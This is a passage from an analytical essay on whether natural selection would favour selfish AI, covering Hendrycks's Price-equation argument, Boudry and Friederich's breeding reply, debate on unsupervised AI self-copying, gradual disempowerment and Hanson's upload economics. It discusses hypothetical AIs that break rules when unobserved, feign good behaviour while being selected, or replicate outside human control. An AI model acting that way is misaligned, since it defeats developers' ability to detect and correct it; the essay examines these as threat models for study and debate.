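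Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it means to. The definition is so broad that it includes an AI that merely takes over someone's job. It is easy to believe that AI will be selfish in this sense, but much harder to establish that it will deceive people and seize power, which is what he fears.

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

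Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of successors an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is the effect of any change in the trait between an individual and its successors.

Suppose 20 percent of agents will break a rule when nobody is likely to notice. Each of them leaves three successors, and each of the other agents leaves two. The average is 2.2, the first term is about 0.07, and the share of rule-breakers rises from 20 percent to 27 percent in one round. Now suppose developers find a third of the rule-breakers among the successors and retrain them successfully. The second term is about −0.09, and the share falls to 18 percent.

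So the equation is compatible with either outcome. Which one occurs depends on how much agents gain by breaking rules and how well developers can detect it, and Hendrycks has no measurements of either. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complained that he had reached extreme conclusions by verbal argument when he could have used one of the many formal models in biology and economics. The complaint is fair, because a model would at least have shown how large the advantage of selfish agents has to be before correction fails.

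He points out that IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learned to play for themselves, and language models later acquired abilities that their developers had not foreseen. This history shows that developers gave up a good deal of transparency to get better performance, but not that the models became more selfish.

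Hendrycks seems to have reached these conclusions without drawing on Hanson, whose work is not among his 87 references. He cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which draws on Hanson, but only for a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips. He started from evolutionary biology, whereas Hanson started from economists who applied selection to human preferences.

### Wolves or dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, but breeders chose the gentle and obedient ones and often killed any that bit people, so selection produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. So far people control it for AI, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself.

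Caplan argued that owners would make uploads docile, much as people bred dogs to be. One reply was that the first owners could choose only among existing human temperaments. That reply fails for AI because developers can shape a model's temperament directly, so the comparison with breeding suits AI better than it suits uploads.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers borrow improvements from one another and sometimes start again from scratch, so AI designs do not descend in separate family lines as animals mostly do. A successful lineage therefore has less chance to build up its own traits. Hanson's clans are much closer to the biological pattern, because each copy inherits everything from one parent. In this respect, Hanson had a better case for natural selection among uploads than Hendrycks has for AI.

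In an appendix, Hendrycks had already answered the point about breeding by arguing that people under competitive pressure don't choose freely. A company may go out of business if it selects its AI for gentleness, and selecting for competitiveness does what natural selection would have done. By the time people notice a dangerous trait, they may also depend on the AI too heavily to withdraw it.

This reply is good when the harm falls on outsiders. A bank may prosper by using a ruthless trading agent while its customers suffer, and letting the bank choose its agents won't fix that. The reply is less convincing when the agent harms its buyer, who has a strong reason to avoid an agent that cheats him. Boudry and Friederich also stress that a domesticated AI need not be safe, since an army could breed it to kill.

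Hendrycks fears that an intelligent AI might behave well only while people are choosing among AIs. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is correct as a point about natural selection, but the danger remains if training can produce selfish goals in some other way.

All three agree that AI that copied itself without supervision would be dangerous. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discussed this possibility in a paper whose abstract appears on The Living Library. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. AI could evolve faster than animals because it can pass on what it has learned and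 improve itself by design. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that AI is further from the second scenario than they suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoked the precautionary principle in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), under which uncertainty about a serious and irreversible danger is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. By then the disagreement was mostly about timing. A rule against unsupervised copying makes sense on either view, although Hanson's hidden copies of John Smith show how hard it might be to enforce.

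### Selection among institutions

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition selects among companies and governments more than among minds. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of national income in the United States, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate.

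Once AI can replace human workers, a company that keeps them has higher costs than one that doesn't. A government that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Those who accept the change eventually displace those who resist it, and human influence shrinks even though nobody set out to reduce it. This can happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asked.

This resembles Hanson's claim that a population's values can change while each mind stays the same. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom on the erosion of core values by evolution and Hanson on the selection of uploads. But their argument does not require AI to have any particular motives. It would work even with perfectly obedient machines, which makes it more robust than Hendrycks's.

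Kulveit and colleagues are also less hopeful than Hanson about redistribution. He thought that people who owned assets, or received the proceeds of a tax on uploads, could live well without working. They argue that a state which supports its citizens no longer depends on them for revenue, and compare it to states that live on oil income and have less need to listen to the public. Citizens with a generous allowance but no bargaining power would stay comfortable only as long as the government wanted them to.

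Oil states are a useful warning but an imperfect comparison, since some democracies had strong institutions before they found oil and kept them afterwards. The argument is strongest for countries that face fierce competition from other states and whose voters already have little power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. If the loss of jobs and power led to unrest that disrupted data centre construction, the process might stall before it became irreversible.

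### Hanson's later worry about culture

Hanson has continued to expect very fast growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a post in which he wrote that the world economy would probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. The critic quoting him is much more worried about AI and did not find his arguments reassuring. AI agents already do skilled work, so the transition now looks likely to start well before "the next few centuries" are over.

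Two of Hanson's later essays, "How to Fix Cultural Drift" (2023) and "Beware Cultural Drift" (2024), concern a different danger. In Kulveit and colleagues' summary, he argues that societies have lost some of the feedback that used to favour customs and beliefs that are good for people, so harmful ones can accumulate. He thinks the eventual result could be catastrophic, though not necessarily the end of humanity.

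In 1994 Hanson had described what happens when selection is very strong, and now he worried that it had become too weak. The two positions are compatible, because selection can remove both harmful and pleasant customs, but they make it hard to call more competition simply good or bad. Kulveit and colleagues add a complication that applies less to uploads. A culture that ruined its human followers used to die out with them, but one that AI systems can carry and spread might survive the people it harmed.

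Hanson once compared people repelled by an upload future to parents thinking of disowning a child. The comparison is easier to accept for uploads, who would remember human childhoods, than for trained models. One could still call the models descendants because they learned from human writing, but how much they resembled humans would depend on what developers chose to teach them.

### If uploads come second

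AI may help bring about uploads, since automatic image analysis is a large part of why brain mapping has become cheaper. But uploads would then arrive in an economy where the cost of AI already determines wages. Suppose an AI can do a year of Ann's work for $1,000, while a copy of Ann costs $10,000 a year to run. No copy of her could earn a living by drafting contracts, however little she wanted beyond her running costs. Lenders would have no reason to prefer her to Beth, who wants much more, because neither could repay a loan.

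If AI came first, rich people might upload and pay for copies out of their savings. In Hanson's scenario a copy was often the best investment, but in this one it would be an expense. Those who copied themselves freely would eventually run out of money. Selection would favour people who put their money into AI and made few copies, which is nearly the reverse of what he predicted.

Uploads could still find work if clients wanted something that AI did not offer. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. A client who shared that hope might hire Ann to supervise the machines that had replaced her, and pay her well above $10,000 because her motives were human. Her clan would then have a financial reason to keep those motives human, or at least to convince clients that it had.
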